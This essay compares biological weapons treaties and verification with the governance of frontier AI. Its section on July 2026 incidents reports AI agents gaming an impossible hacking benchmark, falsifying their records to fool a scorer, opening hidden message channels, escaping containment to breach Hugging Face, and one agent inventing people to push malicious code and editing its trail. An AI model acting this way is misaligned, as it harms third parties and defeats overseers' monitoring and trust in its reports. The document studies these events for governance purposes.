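# What biological weapons governance can and cannot teach AI governance

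## The biological weapons regime and the AI systems it is compared with

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or toxins to harm people, animals or crops. International law forbids these weapons mainly through two treaties, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972. National laws, export controls and United Nations procedures support the treaties. Artificial intelligence has no comparable regime, and governments and companies are arguing over what rules the most capable AI systems need. Some people in this debate cite the biological record because states gave up a whole class of weapon, and others because a major party to the BWC kept making such weapons in secret. Both arguments depend on the two fields being alike in the respects that matter.

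### The biological weapons regime

Governments negotiated the Geneva Protocol under the League of Nations, after the gas warfare of the First World War. It prohibits using chemical and biological weapons in war, but not developing, making or storing them. A state could therefore lawfully keep a biological arsenal "just in case", as *The Norm against Biological Weapons*, part of the online course Nonproliferation E-Learning, puts it.

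The BWC closed that gap. Negotiations began in 1968, the United States renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, and the treaty opened for signature on 10 April 1972. It took effect on 26 March 1975. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), in *Biological Weapons Convention*, describes it as the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It has 15 articles. In Article I, the parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. A general-purpose criterion defines these weapons by the purpose for which a state holds an agent or toxin, rather than by a list. Other articles oblige parties to destroy existing stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes, to refrain from helping anyone else acquire such weapons, and to assist a party endangered by a violation.

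Article I does not list use among the acts it prohibits. Instead, the treaty reaffirms the Geneva Protocol's ban on use, as the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* points out. At a 1996 review conference, the parties agreed that any use would in effect violate the BWC as well.

Under Article X, parties also undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Some importing states want to be able to challenge refusals of export licences under this article, while exporting states insist on their sovereign right to refuse. The dispute is decades old, and *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), lists it among the points that negotiators still contested in August 2026.

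Membership is close to universal, with 189 states parties by the UN's count. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025) lists Comoros and Kiribati as the last two to join, both in 2025. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives a total of 190 after the same two accessions, but *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, agrees with the UN figure. All five permanent members of the Security Council belong. Egypt and Syria have signed but not ratified, and Israel has done neither.

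Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, the BWC has no international organisation with its own inspectors to enforce it. A state that suspects another of cheating can consult that state, bilaterally or in a meeting of the parties, or complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The Council has never carried one out, and in 2022 it voted down Russia's request for one over laboratories in Ukraine. The UN Secretary-General has a separate mechanism for investigating alleged use, but it gives no access to a suspected stockpile.

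The parties fund an Implementation Support Unit instead of an inspectorate. They set it up in 2006 within UNODA's Geneva branch. It organises meetings, helps states join the treaty and carry it out, and collects their declarations. In 2022 the parties decided to enlarge it from three staff to four.

The declarations, which diplomats call confidence-building measures, date from 1986. By 15 April each year, governments are supposed to report on their research centres and biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. The most reports submitted in one year is 113, from about three in five of the parties, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit. No institution has the job of checking whether the reports are true. James Giordano of the US National Defense University, who otherwise admires the norm that the treaty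 established, adds that they vary in quality as well as in number (Giordano 2025, in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*).

National governments are responsible for controls at the laboratory level. Article IV of the BWC requires each party to prohibit and prevent biological weapons work on its own territory. Security Council Resolution 1540, of 2004, obliges all states, including those outside the treaty, to adopt and enforce controls against non-state groups. It requires governments to build legal capacity but does not specify how laboratories should be run, and Giordano finds compliance uneven. Laboratory oversight therefore differs a good deal from country to country. In the United States, a federal programme registers and inspects laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins. For exports, the states in the Australia Group maintain shared control lists that provide a partial common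 standard, but membership is limited and the commitments are voluntary.

The regime's record is mixed. Known use of biological weapons since 1975 has been very rare, and the best-documented attacks came from individuals and small groups, not armies. But the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, ran a vast weapons programme in violation of it. The parties have never agreed on procedures for verifying one another's compliance, and negotiations on a binding protocol halted in 2001. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings since 2006, nonetheless sees an underlying success. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he notes that the weapons did not spread as many commentators had feared, and he gives the treaty a major part of the credit. The reason they did not spread widely is harder to establish than the fact that they did not.

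In 2022 the parties to the treaty set up a working group to strengthen it. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had settled, formally or informally, about 93.5 per cent of a draft report. But the group decides by consensus, Iran and Russia have raised objections, and five working days remain, from 7 to 11 December 2026. A review conference in 2027 would then take up the result. The draft provides for a mechanism for scientific advice, another for international cooperation, and a further working group in which states would keep discussing verification, but even full agreement would not produce inspectors.

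### What there is to govern in AI

The AI systems in this comparison are mostly large language models and the products that companies build on them. A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights come from training rather than being written by hand. During training, software gives the model a passage of text, measures how far off its prediction of the next word was, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this over trillions of words. Further training reinforces answers that people or automatic checks have rated highly, and at this stage developers also try to make the model refuse dangerous requests. Developers do not specify the resulting abilities one by one, and they learn much of what a model can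 do by testing it after training.

Training frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time, takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute. People measure compute either in arithmetical operations (FLOP) or in chips, usually as H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would cover only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40 per cent of that speed, one chip would need almost 8,000 years to reach the bill's threshold, and 30,000 chips would need about three months.

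When training ends, the product is a file. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, at a tiny fraction of what it cost to make. Deployment means putting the model to use, and the first users are often the developer's own staff, weeks or months before any customer. (The FRONTIER Act's authors had this in mind: the bill would let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's internal use as well as its release.)

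Developers deploy models in two main ways. With a closed model, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls or rents, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can monitor those requests, refuse some, cut off a user, or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and people can run and alter them on their own machines. Outside researchers and small firms benefit greatly from this, but the developer cannot see what users do or recall the copies if a danger is discovered later.

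A model on its own only produces output. An AI agent is a system that connects a model to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. The model proposes an action, software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. Agents can work this way for hours, often without a person approving each step.

Few organisations can train a frontier model. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba and several others compete with them and have published many of the strongest open-weight models. These are private companies selling a general-purpose product to a great many people, whereas the big biological weapons programmes of the twentieth century belonged to states, which hid them.

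### Three kinds of harm

People who cite biological weapons in arguments about AI may have different harms in mind. One is misuse, in which a person, group or government uses an AI system to cause harm deliberately, for instance by breaking into computer networks or getting help with a biological weapon. In the second example, the two fields overlap directly. Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the BWC working group, opened its August 2026 session by pointing to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The parts of the biological regime that deal with non-state groups, chiefly Resolution 1540 and the licensing of laboratories, are the natural place to look for lessons about misuse.

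Loss of control is an unintended harm in which an AI agent pursues something its operators did not want, and they fail to notice or cannot stop it in time. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes several bills in which American legislators have begun to address this possibility. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. One of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's criteria for superintelligence is the capacity to keep operating when a human tries to switch the system off. The BWC has no clause on unintended harm of this kind because it addresses governments that decide to acquire weapons. Laboratory safety rules against accidental release are a closer comparison.

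Military use is the third, and legally it is the closest to what the BWC regulates, because any agreement would be between states and would govern their own armed forces. States have made little progress towards one. On 21 November 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, the parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons gave a group of experts two years to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it would be binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. The US Treasury Secretary said after a meeting in China that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed there that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement.

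A lesson can apply to one of these harms but not another. Laboratory licensing might be a good model for vetting the customers of a closed AI system, but it would do nothing to control an army's targeting software.

### Rules on frontier AI in late 2026

Much of what governs frontier models day to day is company policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that names dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards the company intends to have in place when a model reaches them. The companies can rewrite these frameworks themselves. The European Union's AI Act is law, and requires developers of the largest general models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, but it exempts systems built solely for military purposes. In the United States, the states have acted first, and there is no comprehensive federal statute, Keith (2026)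 reported on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. California requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027, and Connecticut adopted a broad AI law in 2026 over the industry's objections. Internationally, one binding AI treaty is open for signature, a Council of Europe convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had 21 signatories when the Council of Europe (2026) announced Albania's signature in June, and the EU had ratified it the month before, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention excludes national defence, and neither it nor any other treaty sets a ceiling on what anyone may train.

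Some of this may change soon. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two original sponsors, is rewriting the bill so that it would not override stricter state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her version would also require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. The president, however, opposes what he calls globalist regulation of AI. The nearest thing to a negotiation between governments on advanced AI is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the United States and China agreed to in September. The White House said then that the dialogue would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

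## When a lesson from one technology applies to another

Anyone who draws a lesson for AI from biological weapons relies on an argument of this form:

1. Measure M had result R for biological weapons because conditions C held.
2. C holds for AI too, or something else does the same job there.
3. So M would probably have a result like R for AI.

A measure and a result can occur together without one causing the other, so it is easy to credit the measure wrongly. If governments have already lost interest in a weapon, a ban on it will look successful whatever the terms.

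The second line allows for substitutes, as the history of missile treaties shows it should. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and asked for on-site inspections, because the Soviet Union launched military missiles and space rockets from the same facilities with the same boosters. Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviet military was putting missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still left from well-known launch sites. American analysts could now tell the two apart in satellite pictures, and the superpowers agreed to missile limits without on-site inspections. It would have been wrong to conclude in 1964 that missile limits require inspectors, because they require information that can also be gathered in other ways.

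A difference between the two fields matters to an argument of this kind only if it affects the feature the argument relies on. Pathogens are alive and AI models are files, but that has no bearing on whether governments would fill in an annual declaration honestly. Differences that do matter can make success in AI governance more likely or less likely. A government can hide biological weapons work in an ordinary-looking laboratory, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide. Someone who believes that nobody can verify the BWC therefore has less reason to believe the same of a limit on AI training. But a government can destroy a stock of weapons, while nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, which weakens any lesson for AI that rests on the destruction of old arsenals.

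Pessimistic lessons need the same scrutiny as hopeful ones. The Soviet Union's cheating on the BWC is a reason to expect cheating on an AI treaty only if the conditions that made cheating attractive and easy to hide also apply to AI.

### Why some bans have held

To fill in C, we need to know why arms control works when it does. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, base their explanation on cases from the medieval popes' ban on the crossbow to the treaty on cluster munitions. They count an agreement as a success if states hold back in developing, stockpiling, deploying or using a weapon, and they accept that even the best agreements have some violators. In their account, success depends on whether states want the restraint (desirability) and can carry it out (feasibility).

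Desirability is a weapon's military value set against its perceived horribleness. A weapon can seem horrible because it causes needless suffering, because soldiers cannot aim it at combatants alone, or because it threatens the political order or stability in a crisis. Military value counts for more. Nuclear weapons are worse than poison gas by any measure of suffering, but their owners have kept them because they give a decisive advantage, while most states have given up gas. Gas still has some military value, because the threat of it forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which slows them down and spoils their aim. Low value therefore does not fully explain why states gave it up, and Scharre and Lamberth add the fear that an enemy will reply in kind. Nazi Germany killed great numbers of people with gas, but never used it against a power that could retaliate with gas.

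Feasibility has four main factors:

- whether the parties are clear about what the agreement forbids
- whether they are able to comply
- whether they can tell that others are complying
- how many states have to take part

Simple prohibitions do better than complicated ones, especially in wartime. The rule "no gas" mostly lasted, while rules that allowed submarines and bombers to attack some targets but not others collapsed once countries at war found how hard they were to follow. Older bans also make newer ones easier. The modern prohibitions on chemical and biological weapons build on a condemnation of poison that goes back to ancient Hindu texts.

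The BWC meets some of these conditions but not others. Biological weapons have provoked revulsion for longer than most weapons, and their military value is disputed. The treaty bans them in any quantity, so its central rule is about as clear as "no gas". But many countries can make biological weapons, so many had to join. Verification is a bigger weakness. Scharre and Lamberth think that weapons states can develop in secret may need a formal inspection regime, which the BWC lacks. They still rank the bans on chemical and biological weapons among the most successful agreements. If they are right, a strong desire for restraint can make up for poor verification, at least among governments that share that desire, which the Soviet government evidently did not.

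The account explains old cases better than it predicts new ones, because nobody knows the military value of a new technology in advance, and perceived horribleness is also hard to foresee. Scharre and Lamberth admit they cannot see why death by poison is worse than many other deaths in war. For AI, they reject a ban on all military uses as impractical, comparing it to a pledge in the late nineteenth century to fight without industrial technology. They think states might agree to limit particular uses, but say it is too early to know which.

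### The dead zone

The political scientist Tristan Volpe's essay on verification in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024) draws on his research with Jane Vaynman. He points out that all technology is dual use to some degree, yet states have managed to control some of it, from nuclear reactors to rockets. He explains why control varies across technologies by how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use and how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian life and the armed forces.

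Distinguishability determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. A rival can count battleships from a distance because they carry heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship has. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, notes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent. An outsider has to get close to find out which. Integration determines what else inspectors learn once they are close. They learn about a few isolated plants if the technology is confined to them, but if whole industries and much of the armed forces depend on it, they also pick up trade secrets and military weaknesses unrelated to the treaty.

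| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970. States agreed limits with little need for inspectors. | Warships and combat aircraft. States agreed limits and checked them from outside or through restricted inspections. |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material. States accepted intrusive inspections. | Biotechnology, cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons. States have agreed very little that they can verify. |

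When a technology is widespread and its military use is hard to distinguish from civilian use, governments most need intrusive inspections but are least able to accept them. Volpe calls this combination a "dead zone" for arms control and puts biotechnology in it.

The BWC's existence does not refute his claim, which is about agreements that the parties can verify. The Chemical Weapons Convention is harder to explain, because it has inspectors even though chemical plants supply almost every industry and a pesticide factory is difficult to tell from a weapons factory from outside. The narrow role of chemical weapons in most armed forces, which meant that inspectors would see few other military secrets, does not explain the difference, because biological weapons had a narrow role too. The two variables probably explain why verifying the BWC was always going to be difficult, but not why the attempt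 failed altogether. Daley makes a similar point, saying that ordinary political disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls also contributed to the failure of the negotiations.

By the same tests, AI software looks even less promising than biotechnology. Scharre and Lamberth observe that an AI-guided missile can look identical to one without AI, and a government could install forbidden software after inspectors leave. They compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and expect armed forces to use much of it for routine work such as predicting when equipment will need repair. Biological weapons never spread through a military in that way, so inspections for them would have revealed less about its other activities.

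Daley places the large chip clusters that train frontier AI models somewhere between missiles in silos and biotechnology in how easily arms control could cover them. A cluster is fairly easy to find because it is a physical installation that uses a lot of power and depends on a concentrated supply chain. But the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes, and close monitoring could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power. The difficulty therefore depends on what a treaty would regulate, since an agreement about the number of chips in a building faces a different problem from one about what a model is for.

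Drawing on other cases in the dead zone, Volpe advises governments to regulate smaller parts of the problem and to set norms of behaviour. These norms apply to acts that others can observe, so checking compliance requires less access to laboratories or code, but a government may discover a violation only after the harm is done.

### What comparisons are good for

More has been written comparing AI with nuclear technology than with biological weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the years around the invention of the bomb, deterrence, treaties and international agencies, and the safety regulation of power stations. Hatz also reports the usual objections to the comparison, which are that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses throughout the economy,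 that private companies lead AI development, that AI changes quickly, that software is hard to detect, and that people disagree about how dangerous AI is. She accepts these differences but finds that authors use the comparison in several ways that do not require the two technologies to be closely alike.

Comparisons with nuclear weapons can supply concepts for AI governance. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the nuclear idea of mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any one state from trying to dominate the rest. Nuclear history also provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it thought the plan would lock in American dominance, and states could reject AI proposals that freeze another country's lead for the same reason. The comparison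 also widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. Governments in the 1940s seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, which makes it harder to dismiss a similar idea for computing power as absurd.

The biological record can do all of this as well. For instance, the general-purpose criterion is a useful concept for writing rules about a technology too varied to list. But neither a concept nor a longer list of policies predicts anything. A warning predicts that a measure will fail, so it needs an account of C just as a hopeful lesson does. Hatz's sample also favors the comparison, because she included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Some of those works contain warnings. Nobody can rerun history without the measure in question, and the early attempt to control nuclear technology is a single case.

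Other writers think that comparisons with arms control can do harm, and their best argument concerns motives. Daley believes that AI negotiators should study how earlier treaties handled verification, but he calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Some Cold War agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance that it was vulnerable to the other. If a lead in AI could turn into a lasting monopoly, the leader might have no comparable reason to accept limits, or even to let rivals monitor its progress. Studying how the superpowers counted missiles could help a diplomat design an excellent monitoring system, but it wouldn't make states want an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, also start from motives, saying that the United States, China and others are investing so heavily because AI could greatly amplify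 a state's power.

This argument is serious, but it shows only that a particular condition may be missing. That is a reason to look for the conditions behind a precedent rather than to ignore precedents. Whether the condition holds also depends on what governments believe. Daley thinks an agreement to warn each other of large training runs is most plausible when neither side can be certain that a lead would last. We cannot learn from arms control history whether Washington and Beijing will see the race that way.

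### "A ban without inspections can hold"

Someone might conclude from the BWC that an arms control treaty can hold without formal inspections. "Hold" has to mean that most states comply most of the time, since the Soviet programme rules out anything stricter. One treaty cannot show which of its features mattered, but Scharre and Lamberth list other agreements that had no formal inspections. The Geneva Protocol and the 1899 ban on expanding bullets restrict use in war, which an enemy is likely to notice. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s limited missiles, both of which rivals could count from outside. The BWC forbids possession of something that fits inside an ordinary laboratory, where rivals cannot easily see it. If visibility did not sustain the treaty, other conditions must have, and there are at least four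 candidates.

A government that sees no great use for a weapon has little reason to cheat on a ban. This does not apply to AI as a whole, because military planners tend to regard it as a game-changing technology and the same systems are commercially valuable. It might still apply to a particular use of AI that armed forces do not much want.

Arms control agreements often record choices that governments have already made for other reasons. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, gives the example of the Washington Naval Treaty, whose main parties were already limiting their shipbuilding to save money. The BWC fits this pattern. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and a study by Seth Carus, cited in the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, found that 23 countries had or probably had a programme at some point after 1915 and that most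 of them had abandoned it by the time they signed. The ban may therefore have caused less disarmament than its record suggests. The United States, Russia and China are all competing to exploit AI, and Péczeli sees little political will to negotiate restraint. She recommends starting with things that governments have already decided not to do.

"No biological weapons" is a line everyone recognises, even if the status of a given laboratory is arguable. A ban on AI would lack that clarity because people do not agree on what counts as AI. A ceiling on training compute would be precise, but as methods improve, developers can get the same capability from less compute, so the ceiling would gradually stop limiting capability as intended. Scharre and Lamberth find that bans on new weapons are more likely to succeed when they focus on intent, as the ban on lasers meant to blind people does, than when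 they specify technical details. The BWC's general-purpose criterion similarly focuses on intent, so it may offer a lesson that transfers to AI.

One condition for applying the BWC's lessons to AI is that countries can survive a rival's cheating. The BWC survived Soviet cheating, presumably because the hidden programme did not decide the Cold War and the other powers had nuclear and conventional forces to fall back on. If a secret AI project could give one country a lasting advantage, its rivals would be too late if they found out afterwards. They would want proof of compliance from the start, and without it they would have a strong reason to cheat first. The condition is much easier to meet if AI leads turn out to be brief.

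The lesson could still apply to some kinds of agreement if something else replaced the low temptation to cheat that the BWC seems to have relied on. If rivals could detect large training runs from outside, by their chips and power consumption, a limit on such runs might hold without inspectors for the same reason the naval treaty did. But it would not affect models that already exist.

A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons would be closer to the BWC. Outsiders could not verify it, since they cannot see inside another country's command system. But the line is easy to state, and most leaders probably don't want to give up that decision. The United States adopted such a rule for itself in a 2023 declaration on military AI. Péczeli cites it as an example of a norm that could spread even though it is difficult or impossible to verify. The condition most likely to fail is the lack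 of temptation, because a government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might see military value in a system that could retaliate without them.

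## Contagion and autonomous action

Some lessons that people draw from biology depend on the unstated assumption that the hazard spreads without pursuing a goal. Contagion is spread through replication and transmission. A virus copies itself in one person and reaches the next through contact or shared air, but it has no aims. Autonomous agency means choosing actions towards a goal and adjusting them when something gets in the way. An AI agent has it, in the limited sense that matters here, if it meets a blocked connection and looks for another, whether or not it is conscious.

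In a biological attack, a government or group chooses the target and the timing, and the organism has no intentions of its own. Treaties and criminal laws therefore deal with the people, while laboratory rules and public health measures deal with the organism. An AI agent, unlike an organism, may deliberately try to escape containment.

Viruses can get around obstacles in a sense, because mutation produces variants at random and those that escape existing immunity leave more descendants. But this takes many rounds of infection, whereas an AI agent can read an error message and try something else within a minute.

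### The arithmetic of an outbreak

Epidemiologists describe contagion with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If a fraction p of the population is completely immune and people mix at random, each case causes R(1 − p) new ones. The outbreak shrinks when that number is below 1, or equivalently when p is greater than 1 − 1/R.

For R = 3, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 67 per cent. If half the population is immune, each case causes 1.5 more, so 100 cases lead to 150 and then 225. If three-quarters are immune, each case causes 0.75 more, so 100 cases lead to 75 and then about 56. A vaccine that works in nine out of ten people would have to reach about 74 per cent of the population to make 67 per cent immune.

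Above the herd immunity threshold, people who are not immune benefit as well, because most chains of infection die out before reaching them. This works because a virus does not select its next host. But an attacker who can test all of an organisation's computers will select an insecure one to break into, even if two-thirds of them are secure. With ten computers, each having an independent two-in-three chance of being secure, the chance that all ten are secure is (2/3)^10, or less than 2 per cent. Even with 100 computers that are each 99 per cent likely to be secure, the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of finding an insecure one.

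Better security lowers an attacker's odds of success and slows them down. But however many computers are secured, that doesn't make the remaining weak ones safe. An attacker who fails everywhere can also switch to a different method that fewer of the computers may be secure against.

### Weapons that do not spread and software that does

Biological weapons are not always contagious, and we cannot assume that AI never is. Many of the agents in past state arsenals did not spread readily from person to person. Anthrax, the best known, almost never does, and toxins are poisons that cannot reproduce. These weapons therefore harm few people beyond those directly exposed. R, the average number of people each case infects, is close to zero, so there is no herd immunity threshold to reach, and immunity protects only those who have it.

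Software has been copying itself between computers since the 1980s. A computer worm spreads by following fixed instructions, so it is contagious but not an agent. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. A researcher then registered a web address that the program checked before running, which made new copies shut down, and the worm had no way to respond. An AI agent that runs only on its developer's servers can respond but does not spread. Lessons that depend on contagion therefore fit some software better than they fit anthrax, which rarely spreads between people.

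### What AI agents did in July 2026

The best evidence on autonomous action by AI comes from two sets of tests that went wrong. In one, between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the agents ran on a highly capable model that OpenAI kept for internal research, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

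The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

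OpenAI let outside investigators examine what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at the company for six days on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 exchanged messages anyway through an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

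The attack grew out of a larger effort to get a passing score on impossible tasks. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They treated these flags as useless because they wrongly inferred that an automatic scorer would read their records and reject any flag obtained by cheating. So they divided up the work of fooling the scorer. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others information. Others developed ways to falsify their records. At least 96 records contain falsified steps, though those the investigators found were small trials. The agents targeted Hugging Face mainly because it might hold clues about how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, they gained control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

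The clearest example of agents finding a new route after one was closed came before the attack. In late June, agents had taken over an internal service that supplied them with software packages and were using it to leave messages for one another. Their activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, wiped the messages, fixed the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages in the rebuilt service, and they soon found another way to reach the internet. The internal model had been in training while the earlier channels were open, so repairing the service did not undo what training had already reinforced.

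The counts in this account are more reliable than the explanations of motive. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to sort through it. The model made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was describing, and could have misled the researchers without their noticing.

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models had access to the real internet while attempting a hacking challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of their 43 runs (about a fifth), and agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol took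 the other two, in 1 of their 35 runs.

Those fractions are a poor guide to how often such actions would happen elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Separately, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents used the accounts and material it left behind.

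### Fear of blowback

Blowback is harm that a weapon does to its user's own side. A contagious weapon might infect the attacker's own troops or population, so even a ruthless government has a reason to avoid it. If fear of blowback is why states have held back, their restraint does not depend on inspectors or trust.

This explanation covers only contagious agents and is not very strong even for them. States that worried about blowback could choose agents that do not spread, which also made it easier for commanders to predict who would be affected. The fear probably influenced which agents states stockpiled more than whether they gave up their arsenals. The Soviet programme worked on highly contagious agents regardless.

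In June 2017, a destructive computer program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. If they were right, any fear of blowback was not enough to prevent the attack.

Someone who sends an AI agent against a chosen target has less to fear from blowback, since the agent does not spread on its own. But a developer that loses control of its agents may be harmed by them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. A developer that expects such harm has a selfish reason to be cautious whatever its rivals do. The lesson about blowback from biological weapons could therefore apply to loss of control, though it hardly applies to deliberate misuse.

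But fear of blowback restrains decision-makers only if the harm would fall on them and they expect it beforehand. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI ran the test. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations a day after bringing the rebuilt service online, and did not end all work on the internal model until 25 July, when the harm was clear. Fear of blowback came late, and competition gives each developer a reason to take it less seriously.

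### Barriers and safety levels

Laboratories that handle pathogens work at one of four biosafety levels. Each level adds precautions to those of the level below, such as restricted entry, protective equipment and controlled airflow. The right level depends on how dangerous and transmissible the organism is, whether a treatment exists, and what work is planned.

Anthropic borrowed this scheme in September 2023 for its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Models with more dangerous capabilities needed better protection against theft and misuse, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not provide it. In May 2025, it applied the level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing whether the model required them.

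It is sensible to increase precautions with the hazard and to prepare them in advance. But laboratory staff usually know which organism they have before they open the container, while a developer learns a model's hazard level only after training it. Anthropic also graded its own models, whereas in many countries outside rules govern a laboratory's choices.

Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, is built around safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. Anthropic still assesses hazards, but it dropped the unconditional promise to pause, and would no longer hold back for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. That promise was what made its levels most like biosafety levels, because a laboratory that cannot meet the requirements of the highest biosafety level is not supposed to do the work, however far ahead another laboratory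 may be.

Even a strictly enforced version would have had to deal with AI systems that might deliberately look for gaps in their containment. Barriers in a biological laboratory have to withstand leaks, worn equipment and human mistakes, but pathogens do not look for ways out. The barriers still sometimes fail. In 1978, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a laboratory in the building where she worked.

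If two barriers each fail one time in 100, for unrelated reasons, both fail at once one time in 10,000. But an agent that keeps probing both makes each failure more likely, and something it learns at one barrier may help it through the other, so multiplying the two failure rates overstates the protection. The barrier around OpenAI's agents also had a deliberate opening, the software service, which the agents needed for their work.

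OpenAI's planned improvements take account of this by including several independent layers of control and the regular use of its own models to search for weaknesses. In biological laboratories, biosecurity is a closer equivalent to these measures than air filters and sealed rooms are. It protects pathogens from people who might steal or misuse them, through vetting, limits on access and the supervision of staff. Biosecurity rules are designed for the possibility that someone inside the building plans to steal or misuse a pathogen, which makes them more relevant to AI agents than the rules against leaks.

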